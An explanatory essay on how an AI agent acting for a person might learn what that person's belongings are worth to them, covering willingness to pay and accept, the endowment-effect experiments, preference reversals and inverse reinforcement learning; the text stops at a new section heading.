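# Can an AI agent learn what a person's assets are worth to them?

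## What it means for an asset to be worth something to its owner

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions with real effects on someone's behalf, such as selling a bicycle, booking a flight or deleting old files. The person it acts for is its principal. To act well, the agent needs to know the principal's valuation of whatever is at stake, meaning what the asset is worth to that person in that situation. A valuation can't usually be looked up the way a market price can. Decision analysts, psychologists and economists have argued for some sixty years about how to elicit a person's valuation, and about whether the person has a settled one at all. These questions now matter for software because AI agents have already traded people's belongings for them.

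Suppose Ana owns a bicycle and a portable drive. Bicycles like hers sell for about $300. She would not sell hers for less than $400, but if she didn't already own it, she would pay only $220 for it. If she were moving abroad next week, she would accept $150. The drive sells for $60 at any electronics shop, but hers holds photographs that exist nowhere else, and she would not sell it for $5,000.

### Market price, replacement cost and valuation

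The $300 is a market price. Professional appraisers follow rules from the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC). Its *International Valuation Standards* (2024) defines market value as the estimated amount for which an asset should change hands between a willing buyer and a willing seller, both well informed and neither under compulsion, after proper marketing. Nothing about Ana affects this amount, and for most purposes the standards tell appraisers to leave out anything peculiar to one buyer or seller, such as a tax benefit that only the present owner enjoys. The standards define value to a particular owner separately, as "investment value", and IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) adds the word "worth" to that entry.

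Replacement cost is what it would take to get the owner an equivalent thing. For the bicycle, that is about $300 and an afternoon of looking. The drive would take $60 to replace, but no amount of money would replace the photographs.

Courts choosing among these measures mostly avoid the owner's own valuation, even when they admit that it is the real loss. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, and the owners disputed what the government owed them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the value of property "springs from subjective needs and attitudes" and may therefore differ widely between the owner and the taker. But he limited compensation to value that can pass from one owner to another, and held that citizens have to bear the loss of value that comes from idiosyncratic attachment.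 The reasons for such rules are largely practical. It is difficult to assess the value an individual places on a piece of property, and the rule needs to be easy to administer, according to a passage reproduced by the National Academies.

A case from Alaska comes closer to Ana's drive. Police in Anchorage seized Steven Landers's family photographs, wedding pictures and home videotapes, stored them, and later disposed of them without telling him. The trial judge told the jury to use fair market value, and the jury awarded $1 for the photographs and $25 for five videotapes. On appeal, the Supreme Court of Alaska set out the measures that American courts use in such cases (*Landers v. Municipality of Anchorage*, 1996). Some award market value. Others award "value to the owner", which covers monetary loss such as the cost of replacement but leaves out sentiment. A minority let sentiment count.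 The court ordered a new trial on value to the owner, which for Landers meant the price of film, developing and blank tapes. It excluded sentiment because it did not want damages to rest on things that are difficult to measure. An Indiana court that followed the minority rule allowed only for the feelings that such an object normally arouses, so an owner could not settle the matter by testifying that the pictures were "priceless".

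A court can reasonably stop there, because it is dealing with a loss that has already happened and needs a rule that treats litigants alike. An agent still has to decide what to do with the asset. If it valued Ana's drive at the cost of the hardware, it would sell the drive to the first person who offered $65.

### Reservation price, WTP and WTA

An owner's reservation price is the lowest price at which she would sell, and a buyer's is the highest price at which she would buy. Ana's is $400 as an owner and $220 as a buyer. Economists also use two more general terms, which cover things that nobody trades, such as cleaner air or a lower risk of illness. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to get a thing, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to give it up. The economist Jack Knetsch quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who defines economic value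 as what someone would pay for a thing or, if he already has it, what he would demand to part with it.

Stated exactly, let *u*(*m*, *q*) be how well off Ana is with *m* dollars to spend on everything else, where *q* is 1 if she has the bicycle and 0 if she does not. Then:

- WTP is the sum that solves *u*(*m* − WTP, 1) = *u*(*m*, 0).
- WTA is the sum that solves *u*(*m* + WTA, 0) = *u*(*m*, 1).

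In the WTA equation Ana already has the bicycle, so she is richer by one bicycle than in the WTP equation. In standard theory, only that difference in wealth can make the two figures differ, and for a bicycle the effect should be slight.

Suppose Ana has no bicycle and someone gives her $400. Because her WTA is $400, she is now exactly as well off as she would be with the bicycle and without the money. She could therefore spend all $400 on the bicycle and be no worse off, so her WTP is now $400, compared with $220 without the gift. Taken at face value, her answers imply that a $400 windfall raises her WTP for a bicycle by $180, or 45 cents for every extra dollar. Hardly anyone's WTP for a bicycle rises that much with extra money.

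The figures should also be close when the good can be replaced. If the same bicycle is for sale nearby at $300, Ana can accept an offer of $350, buy the other one and keep $50. She has reason to refuse only if avoiding the trouble of finding and fitting out a replacement is worth more than $50 to her. As a buyer, she should never pay more than $300, since she could buy the other one instead. Money is the limiting case, since, as *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* points out, the most anyone would pay for a given sum and the least anyone would accept for it are both that sum.

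For photographs, however, the theory allows a gap of any size between WTP and WTA. According to Weber's (2003) history of the result, Robert Willig noted in 1976 that the two should be close when only the price of a market good changes. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that when the change is in the quantity of something no market supplies, the gap can grow without limit, depending on how well other goods can replace it. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994) give the formula in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. The gap depends on the good's income elasticity (how strongly demand for it rises with income) divided by its elasticity of substitution (how readily other things make up for having less of it). When almost nothing makes up for the loss, the divisor is close to zero and the gap is very large. Ana's budget also limits one amount but not the other.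 She can't pay more to get her photographs back than she owns and can borrow, but there is no such limit on what she could demand for giving them up. She could therefore refuse $5,000 for the pictures and still pay at most $2,000 to recover them without contradicting herself.

Standard theory easily explains the refusal to sell the drive, extravagant as it looks, but the bicycle is harder to explain. Surveys and experiments have often found gaps like Ana's, though in auctions that Shogren and colleagues ran, the gap closed after a few rounds for candy bars and persisted for food with a lower risk of poisoning.

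### One bicycle, several valuations

Ana's floor for her bicycle is $400 in an ordinary week and $150 in the week before she emigrates, although the bicycle and the going rate are the same. An agent that sells it for $300 in the ordinary week leaves her $100 worse off by her own reckoning. If the agent turns down a last offer of $200 just before she emigrates, that costs her at least $50. Her valuation is context-specific, meaning that it depends on her situation and can change a lot while the object stays the same. IVSC lists forced sale among the circumstances an appraiser may have to assume, but the appraiser is then estimating what buyers would pay a seller in a hurry, rather than what the seller would accept.

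The situation includes facts that Ana might never think to mention. If she copied the photographs to another disk this afternoon, the drive's worth to her would fall to about $60. An agent that had correctly learned in the morning that she would refuse $5,000 for the drive would then be badly wrong, although she would still care about the photographs as much as ever.

### What an agent has to find out

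The agent needs a floor price for a sale and a ceiling price for a purchase, but it may not need the exact number. If someone offers Ana $320, the agent only needs to know whether her floor is above or below that.

Offers also differ in more than price. One buyer offers $180 and will collect the bicycle tomorrow, while another offers $240 but cannot come for ten days. To choose between them, the agent needs a rate of exchange between two attributes of the sale, price and collection date, that gives how many dollars make up for a day's delay. The agent can check such a rate against others. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) gives the example of a medical treatment that people value at $50 of their money or two hours of their time. They should then value an hour at about $25, and if they give a very different figure, something is wrong with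 the questions or the answers.

Deciding whether to delete or discard an asset requires a different quantity, the owner's loss if it is destroyed. The owner receives no money in return and often can't recover the asset. Ana's refusal of $5,000 sets only a lower bound on this loss, but a lower bound can be enough. If tidying up the drive carries a one per cent chance of wiping the photographs, the expected loss is at least $50, which is nearly the price of the drive, and a copy costs far less than that. An agent could therefore conclude that it should copy the photographs first without learning what they are worth.

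### Where the information comes from

An agent can learn what Ana's assets are worth to her in five ways, which suit different parts of the problem. She can give it an instruction ("don't take less than $400"), which is clear but goes out of date when she books a flight. The agent can interview her. It can look at her past choices. If she turned down $350 last spring, the lowest price she would accept then was above $350. It can read her records, and may learn more from a one-way ticket or an empty backup log than she would think to mention. It can also use data on other people to get a good idea of what bicycles sell for, but it will learn almost nothing that way about what her photographs mean to her. Economists call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their choices imply they want their revealed preferences.

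Elicitation is any procedure that uses questions or choices to learn a person's valuation or preference. Most elicitation uses a few basic question formats.

An agent can ask the owner directly for a price, for example, "What is the least you would take for the bicycle?" Governments use such questions on a large scale to value things that have no market. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes contingent valuation surveys, in which researchers set up a hypothetical market for something such as an environmental improvement. They ask people the most they would pay for it (WTP) or the least they would accept to go without it (WTA), as though the market were real.

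A choice question, such as "Would you rather have $350 or keep the bicycle?", is easier to answer, but each answer gives only an upper or lower bound on what the bicycle is worth to its owner. Survey researchers get round this by asking different respondents about different prices, which, as Baron notes, requires many more respondents. An agent has only one principal, so it must ask her about several prices. If the lowest price she would accept could be anywhere between $0 and $800, five well-chosen questions will narrow it to a $25 range, provided she answers consistently.

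A matching question asks a person to fill in a blank so that two options are equally good to them: "One buyer offers $180 tomorrow. How much would a buyer who comes in ten days have to offer for you to like both offers equally?" The answer directly gives a rate of exchange, in this case between money and waiting time.

The format of a question can change the value people put on something. It would make no difference to Ana's answers if she had already settled what each asset was worth to her. In experiments Baron reports, people choosing between two safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives, yet many of them had been unwilling to pay its extra cost when asked to name the amount that would make the programmes equal.

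### Four views of the matter

Decision analysis is the discipline with the longest practice in asking such questions. Analysts break a decision into options, uncertainties and values, and ask the person who has to decide about each. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces the field to the 1960s, chiefly at Harvard and Stanford. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard coined the name in a 1966 paper. Some time earlier, according to *Engineering Good Decisions* (Abbas, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026), a participant in a seminar at General Electric had asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste.

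At least four groups disagree about how to treat a person's valuation of an asset. Economists who work from revealed preference believe that people have stable valuations, and that careful enough observation of their choices reveals them. Many psychologists believe that people form a valuation while answering a question about it, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Decision analysts tend to agree that quick answers are unreliable, but believe that structured questioning can help a person form a valuation sound enough to act on. Some AI researchers believe that an agent should treat the valuation as uncertain, and decide whether to act, ask or leave the asset alone based on how uncertain it is.

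## The view that people have stable valuations and choices reveal them

Economists who work from revealed preference treat Ana's $400 valuation as a fact about her that existed before anyone asked. Her answers and choices are imperfect measurements of it. She may be distracted, misunderstand the question, or name a high price because people usually open negotiations that way. The case for this view is that such errors have ordinary causes and remedies. Ana will pay more attention if a careless answer costs her money, and she will make fewer mistakes with practice.

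The view also fits much of everyday life. Ana buys the same coffee every week and buys less of it when the price goes up, and nothing about this suggests that she decides afresh each time what the coffee is worth to her. Most of the odd results in the psychology of choice come from people doing an unfamiliar task once, for small stakes. An economist can reply that these people do have valuations but are still learning the task.

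In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on choices alone, without any account of what goes on in people's heads. On this view, each offer Ana accepts or refuses sets a bound on her floor price, provided she is consistent. If she refuses $420 on Monday and takes $390 on Friday, with nothing else changed, no single floor price fits both choices, and the strict version of the theory can't determine what the bicycle is worth to her.

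### Allowing for noise

The random-utility model deals with this by letting people waver. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927, and the economist Daniel McFadden turned it into a standard statistical tool in the 1970s. In its commonest form, the chance that an owner accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

P(accept *p*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*p* − *v*)/*s*)),

where *v* is her valuation and *s* measures how noisy her choices are. If *s* is close to zero, she accepts everything above *v* and refuses everything below it. If *s* is very large, she might as well toss a coin.

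If Ana's *v* is $400 and her *s* is $50, she accepts $250 about 5% of the time, $350 about 27% of the time, $400 half the time, and $450 about 73% of the time. Her Monday and Friday choices no longer contradict each other, because both offers were close enough to her valuation that either answer was likely.

An agent can use the formula in reverse to estimate *v* from a person's choices. Suppose it knows that *s* is $50 and considers every *v* from $0 to $800 equally likely. Ana then refuses $300, accepts $500, refuses $350 and accepts $450. The chance of these four answers would be 41% if her valuation were $400, 13% if it were $300 or $500, and under 1% if it were $200. The answers should raise the agent's probability that her valuation is between $300 and $500 from 25% to about 87%. If Ana later accepts $350, which she once refused, the agent can keep her earlier answers and add the new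 one, which lowers its best estimate from $400 to about $354.

These calculations depend on what goes into *s*. The noise comes partly from Ana's own wavering and partly from information the agent lacks. If she sells a bicycle for $150 because she is about to emigrate, and the agent doesn't know about the move, the model will treat the sale as a large error or as evidence that she places little value on bicycles.

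### Making honesty the best policy

An agent that waits for real offers learns slowly, and if it asks Ana for her lowest price, she has a reason to exaggerate. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described what economists now call the BDM mechanism, a procedure that removes this reason. Ana writes down the lowest price she would take. The experimenter then draws a price at random, say between $0 and $800. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the bicycle at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps it.

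Her best answer is the true one, $400. If she writes $450 and the draw is $420, she keeps a bicycle worth $400 to her when she could have sold it for $420, so she loses $20 by exaggerating. If she writes $350 and the draw is $370, she has to sell the bicycle for $370 and is $30 worse off. If the draw is below both the true and false figures, or above both, the false figure leads to the same result as the true one. A false figure can therefore hurt her but never help her. In ordinary haggling her figure affects the price she gets, but here it only determines whether she sells. The version for buyers works the same way. The buyer names a maximum price and, if the draw is no higher, buys at the drawn price.

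However, the penalty for a wrong answer is small. If Ana overstates by $50, it matters only when the draw falls between $400 and $450. That happens one time in 16 and costs her $25 on average, so her expected loss is about $1.56. Someone who finds the rules confusing has little financial reason to work them out.

Many people do misunderstand the rules. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014), participants used the mechanism to sell a card that the experimenters would otherwise redeem for $2, so the right answer was $2. Most participants did not give it on their first attempt. Many asked for more, which would make sense if they thought they would be paid their own asking price, as in an ordinary sale. Cason and Plott concluded that economists should not automatically read choices as preferences.

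This result gives the stable-valuation view some support, since it traces a strange answer to a misunderstanding rather than an unsettled preference. It also shows that choices reveal valuations reliably only if people understand the measuring procedure. Cason and Plott could recognise the mistakes because they had set the card's value themselves. Ana's bicycle has no such set value, so if she wrote $450, her answer alone would not show whether she wanted that much or had misread the rules.

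### Preferences that experience brings out

In 1996, Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, proposed a general account of such mistakes, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have consistent preferences but have to discover what they are and how to act on them. People with no experience of a task act on impulse and may look irrational. As they repeat it, with feedback and something at stake, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect what they want. Later, they begin to allow for how other people will behave. If he is right, oddities in people's choices should shrink with practice, which experimenters can test.

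The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a related argument in 2008, although he had produced some of the best-known evidence that the range of options on offer can sway a choice. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* he argued that researchers had focused too much on such effects and neglected inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until a person encounters the right product. For example, a shopper may pick a medium pillow because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but how well she sleeps on it does not depend on the other pillows in the shop.

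Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences become stable, using unpleasant noises because nobody would already have a preference among them. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. The 84 students started in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of noises, and some also heard the noises. Others made easy choices, in which one option was the same noise for fewer points, or hard choices, in which they had to trade points against discomfort. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, heard each noise they chose, and finally rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the rejected noise higher. Random choices would be violations about half the time.

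Among students who had heard the first noises without choosing between them, the violation rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. The rate also fell significantly among those who had only read descriptions and those who had made easy choices. It showed no significant trend among those who had started with hard choices, which Hoeffler and Ariely took to mean that hard choices had already made their preferences more stable. The evidence for that interpretation is weak, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations. There is better evidence that preferences became more stable over the 45 choices, which is what Plott's hypothesis predicts.

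The students who had made easy choices were more confident in their later preferences than those who had made hard ones, but they were no more consistent. Similarly, if Ana has only ever had very low offers for her bicycle, she may feel certain about her floor price without ever having had to test it.

In a second experiment, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as microwaves and running shoes. Half of them chose between the two, and the other half only read about them. All then said how important each attribute was for the average student and gave a range around their answer. The students who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the students weren't answering for themselves, the result is only weak evidence of how well people know their own preferences.

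Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that people new to a kind of product construct their preferences, while experienced buyers come close to having the stable valuations economists assume. Ana buys coffee often enough to have learned what she likes, but she may sell only two or three bicycles in her life and will probably never sell family photographs. So people often lack the experience that is supposed to settle their valuations of the assets an agent would most need to ask about.

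### The mug experiments

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran the best-known test of whether trading and incentives bring owners' and buyers' prices together. In the main experiment of their 1990 paper, students at Cornell first traded tokens for which the experimenters had set a cash value. About as many tokens changed hands as theory predicts, so the students evidently understood how the market worked. The experimenters then gave mugs, which sold for $6 in the campus shop, to 22 of the 44 students. Since they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half, or 11, should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

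To check whether the gap arose only because owners start out richer by one mug, Kahneman and his colleagues added a group of choosers, who could have either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers face the same outcomes as owners, so they are equally rich. In one experiment, the median chooser took the money once it reached $3.12, while the median owner would not sell for less than $7.12. The researchers called this the endowment effect and explained it by loss aversion, a tendency for losses to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. They considered the effect a basic feature of preferences that training or experience would not remove.

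Loss aversion is compatible with stable valuations. Ana could have a settled price of $400 as an owner and $220 as a buyer, and her choices could reveal both. But the agent would then have to know whether she was buying or selling when she made each choice, and it could not use what she once paid for a bicycle as a guide to what she would accept for one.

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, set out to show that the gap arose because participants misunderstood the experiments. Earlier experimenters had each used a different combination of precautions against confusion, such as anonymity, practice rounds or a mechanism that rewards honesty. Plott and Zeiler used all of them. They explained the BDM mechanism at length and had people practise it for real money by pricing 14 lotteries. They found the usual gap for mugs with Kahneman's procedure but none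 with their own. They argued that if changing the procedure can make the gap appear or disappear for the same mug, the gap is poor evidence for a special kind of preference.

One commenter in *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the experiments, objected that this might show only that people can learn to overcome the endowment effect. The commenter also pointed out that buyers in the no-gap version held a mug before naming a price, which could have made them nearly as attached to it as the owners were. The new procedure would then have changed how people felt about the mug as well as how well they understood the task.

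In a comment on Plott and Zeiler's paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reported that the unpublished data from the practice lotteries contained a clear gap between WTP and WTA. They repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. If training works by removing misunderstanding, it is hard to see why it would close the gap for mugs but not for lottery tickets priced by the same method.

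In their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) accepted that the lottery gap existed. They said that they had used the lotteries only as training, that participants had not been trained for the lotteries themselves, and that the data showed people had misunderstood them. Some of the lotteries paid a fixed sum for certain. In the experiment by Isoni and colleagues, 28% of participants put an irrational price on a ticket that was sure to pay 20 pence. On average, about 23% made such an error on each of the sure tickets, compared with about 3.4% in Plott and Zeiler's own experiment, where the experimenters had corrected mistakes in person.

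For the larger lotteries, which had two possible payoffs, the pricing errors differed between sellers and buyers. In the data from Isoni and colleagues, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the highest possible payoff, and 1.8% were at or below the lowest. Of the buying prices, 3.8% were at or above the highest payoff and 14.0% were at or below the lowest. Plott and Zeiler suggested that people asked to sell a ticket are more inclined to think it will win, while people asked to buy it are more inclined to think it will lose. If so, owners and buyers would be pricing what seem to them to be different goods, and a gap between their prices would not be evidence of loss aversion.

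This explanation keeps preferences stable, but it has serious drawbacks. If being asked to sell changes what Ana believes about the thing she is selling, her answer still depends on the question, even if her underlying tastes don't. Plott and Zeiler also acknowledged that they had no general theory of what counts as a misconception. Without one, an economist can attribute any gap that remains after training to a misconception the training missed, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

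Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, followed the Plott and Zeiler design but still found a gap for mugs. They looked separately at people who had never made a dominated choice in the paid practice rounds, meaning a choice that another available choice was sure to match or beat. Even these people, who had shown that they understood the mechanism, asked more for a mug than others would pay. A similar experiment with USB sticks also produced a gap. For lotteries, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found the endowment effect in surveys of 4,000 American adults.

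Misunderstanding is therefore a source of error, and training has closed the gap for mugs in two sets of experiments. The third set is strong evidence against the claim that confusion explains the whole gap, because it found the gap among the people who were least confused. Even where practice makes people more consistent, their answers may have moved towards prices they saw along the way. An economist who treats the final answers as the true ones is assuming that this didn't happen.

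### Inverse reinforcement learning

AI researchers arrived at the same inference through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward function that scores each outcome, and the software learns to act so as to score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the actions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. The method appeals partly because software can observe what people do, even though people find it difficult to write down everything they care about.

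Ng and Russell pointed out that the problem has too many solutions. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed actions are much better than the alternatives. Later researchers often assumed that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(*Q*/*s*), where *Q* is how good the action is for the person and *s* is again the amount of noise.

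Selling the bicycle is worth *p* to Ana and keeping it is worth *v*, so the chance that she sells is exp(*p*/*s*) / (exp(*p*/*s*) + exp(*v*/*s*)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*p*/*s*) gives the random-utility formula. Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences between two replies commonly use the same formula, with the scores of the two replies in place of *p* and *v*. The method can also handle long sequences of actions, so an agent could learn from how many weeks Ana left an advertisement up as well as from the offers she refused.

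### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All of these methods need an assumption about how people make mistakes. The formula above assumes that Ana errs in both directions around her true valuation. Suppose instead that she habitually holds out for *b* dollars more than the bicycle is worth to her. The chance that she accepts an offer then depends on *p* − (*v* + *b*), so her choices can reveal only the sum of *v* and *b*. If the sum is $400, she may value the bicycle at $400 and have no such habit, or value it at $220 and hold out for an extra $180. She would be equally likely to accept any given offer in either case, so more offers would not help distinguish them.

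Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward. Three of the possible explanations of Ana's refusal of $350 are these:

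- Ana is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- Ana wants the opposite and always picks the action that serves her worst.
- Ana wants nothing at all, and refuses by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and found that absurd explanations like these are almost as short as any explanation can be. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible account of Ana, with real wants and recognisable human failings, is probably longer because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

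Adding what Ana says about herself doesn't help on its own. If she says she was silly to refuse $350, that remark is also behaviour, and the reflex explanation covers it too. To learn from such remarks, an observer has to assume that they tend to be sincere and well informed.

The theorem also explains why the argument over mugs was so hard to settle. Kahneman and his colleagues took the owners' high prices as evidence of what owners want, while Plott and Zeiler took them as a mistake. Training changed the prices in some experiments, but we can treat the trained answers as the true ones only if we assume that training removes errors without changing what people want. The LessWrong commenter was questioning that assumption.

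Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of learning what people want, but argued that an observer has to bring in normative assumptions to do it. These are assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and no amount of behaviour can supply them. Hardly anyone would object to some of them, such as that Ana prefers more money to less, other things being equal, and that she doesn't reliably choose what she likes least. Cason and Plott relied on the assumption about money when they treated $2 as the right price for a card worth $2.

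Other researchers, including Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), have put particular human failings into the model. In one of their examples, a person heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Software that assumes people don't make mistakes will infer that this person likes doughnuts best. Software that allows for temptation can infer that the person would rather have eaten at the café. This works to the extent that the programmer has chosen the right failings, and that choice is a normative assumption.

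In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether software could learn the failings from data instead, using simulated people with known biases who moved around small grid worlds. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the software needed a starting point, either a set of tasks where it already knew what the person wanted or the assumption that people come fairly close to acting in their own interests. Knowledge of how the brain makes decisions might be another starting point, since the theorem concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour. It could show, for instance, that Ana turned down an offer without taking in the price.

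These replies rule out the explanations that Ana wants nothing or always acts against her own preferences. The extra $180 is harder to interpret because both explanations for it are plausible human behavior. She may be fond of the bicycle and want to be paid for giving it up, or she may be holding out from a habit that she would be glad to lose. An agent will turn down $300 on her behalf if it believes the first explanation, but accept it if it believes the second.

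## The view that people form a valuation when they are asked

An agent that tries to work out whether Ana is fond of her bicycle or only holding out for a higher price assumes that she has a true floor price. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that for many things people have no such price. Ana has never needed to decide what her bicycle is worth. When someone asks, she thinks of the ride to work, the worn gears and an advertisement she saw last month, and bases a figure on those. A different question would have reminded her of other things and led her to a different figure. In their view, neither would be an inaccurate report of a price she already had.

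*Knowing What You Want* (1980) called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questions can bring them out. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic illustrates the alternative view, that people form a valuation when they are asked, with a joke about a baseball umpire who says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

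In 1991 Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions that a researcher can make about people's values. If people have articulated values, they have a ready answer to most questions about what they want, and the researcher's job is to ask clearly and record accurately. If they have only basic values, they know some general things about what matters to them and have to work out what follows for the question they are asked. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations. People look for cues while they work out an answer, some of which may come from people trying to manipulate them.

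Ana's basic values might include getting to work cheaply, not being cheated and keeping a record of her family. She holds these firmly, but none of them includes a dollar value for a bicycle.

### Two answers about the same pair of bets

The best-known evidence concerns gambles, which an experimenter can describe completely with a few numbers. Take these two:

- The safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.
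- The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had students choose between a safe bet and a long shot with similar average payoffs, and later name a selling price for each bet on its own. In one experiment, 14 students played for real money, set their prices under the BDM mechanism and answered every question three times. One student, whose interview they transcribed, chose between a safe bet that pays 386 points on average and a long shot that pays 385. He chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone prefers one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

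Someone could exploit him in three steps:

1. Sell him the long shot for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. Offer to swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. Buy the safe bet back for 400 points, his own price for it.

He now has neither bet and has lost 150 points, and the trader can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and explained the problem to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how a trader could keep taking their points. Two refused to change anything and said their original answers reflected how they felt.

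The random-utility model allows for noise in people's answers, but noise should not produce one kind of mistake so much more often than the other. In a larger experiment with imaginary money, 173 students answered questions about six pairs of bets. In 42.5% of cases they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite inconsistency occurred in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it. No version fitted, and the closest one implied that the two inconsistencies should be equally common.

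Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it with a roulette wheel for ten weeks. The 44 people who finished a game included casino dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot, and they played with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reported that players chose the safe bet over an attractive long shot 229 times, and then put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases, or 81%. The game also included bets that lose money on average, and for these the players set prices that made the long shot look too bad instead of too good. If they had asked high prices simply because they would rather play than sell, those prices would have been pushed the other way.

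In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott, the economist who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, listed 13 reasons why preference reversals might not matter to economics, including that psychologists had run the experiments. They designed a study to address these objections, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This supports Plott's view that experience makes people consistent. But it doesn't show whether the students' choices or their prices were right about the bets before the penalties began, or whether either was.

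### Why the answers differ

Slovic and his colleagues traced reversals to two effects. One, the compatibility effect, is a tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone pricing the long shot has to answer in points, like the 1,600, so he starts from that number and adjusts down for the poor odds, usually by too little. When he chooses between the bets, he has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight.

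If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. The rate did fall, from 41% to 24%, when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. The effect even appears in predictions, which don't involve preferences. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave students the previous year's market value of 12 companies in dollars, along with each company's rank by profit, and asked them to predict the next market value, either in dollars or as a rank. Students who answered in dollars gave the dollar figure about twice as much relative weight as those who answered with a rank.

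Reversals don't require risk either. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher figure on the later one when naming the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each. Ana might similarly choose the buyer who offers a quick sale and yet name a higher price for the slow one.

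The prominence effect is that the attribute people consider most important counts for more when they choose between options than when they fill in a number to make the options equal. In the road-safety problem that Baron described, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives, but other people's answers to the matching question implied that only 4% would have chosen it. Slovic explains that a choice calls for a reason, and saving lives is an excellent one, while matching calls for a calculation. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, by Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), attributes the difference to the goal of the task and predicts that the main attribute will count for more whenever people are trying to tell options apart.

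The two effects can work together. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared cleaner air with better consumer goods. In one comparison, 41% of people chose cleaner air over an upgraded computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. They may have chosen cleaner air because it seemed nobler, and valued the computer more in cash because computers are normally sold for money.

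### Strong feelings without a dollar value

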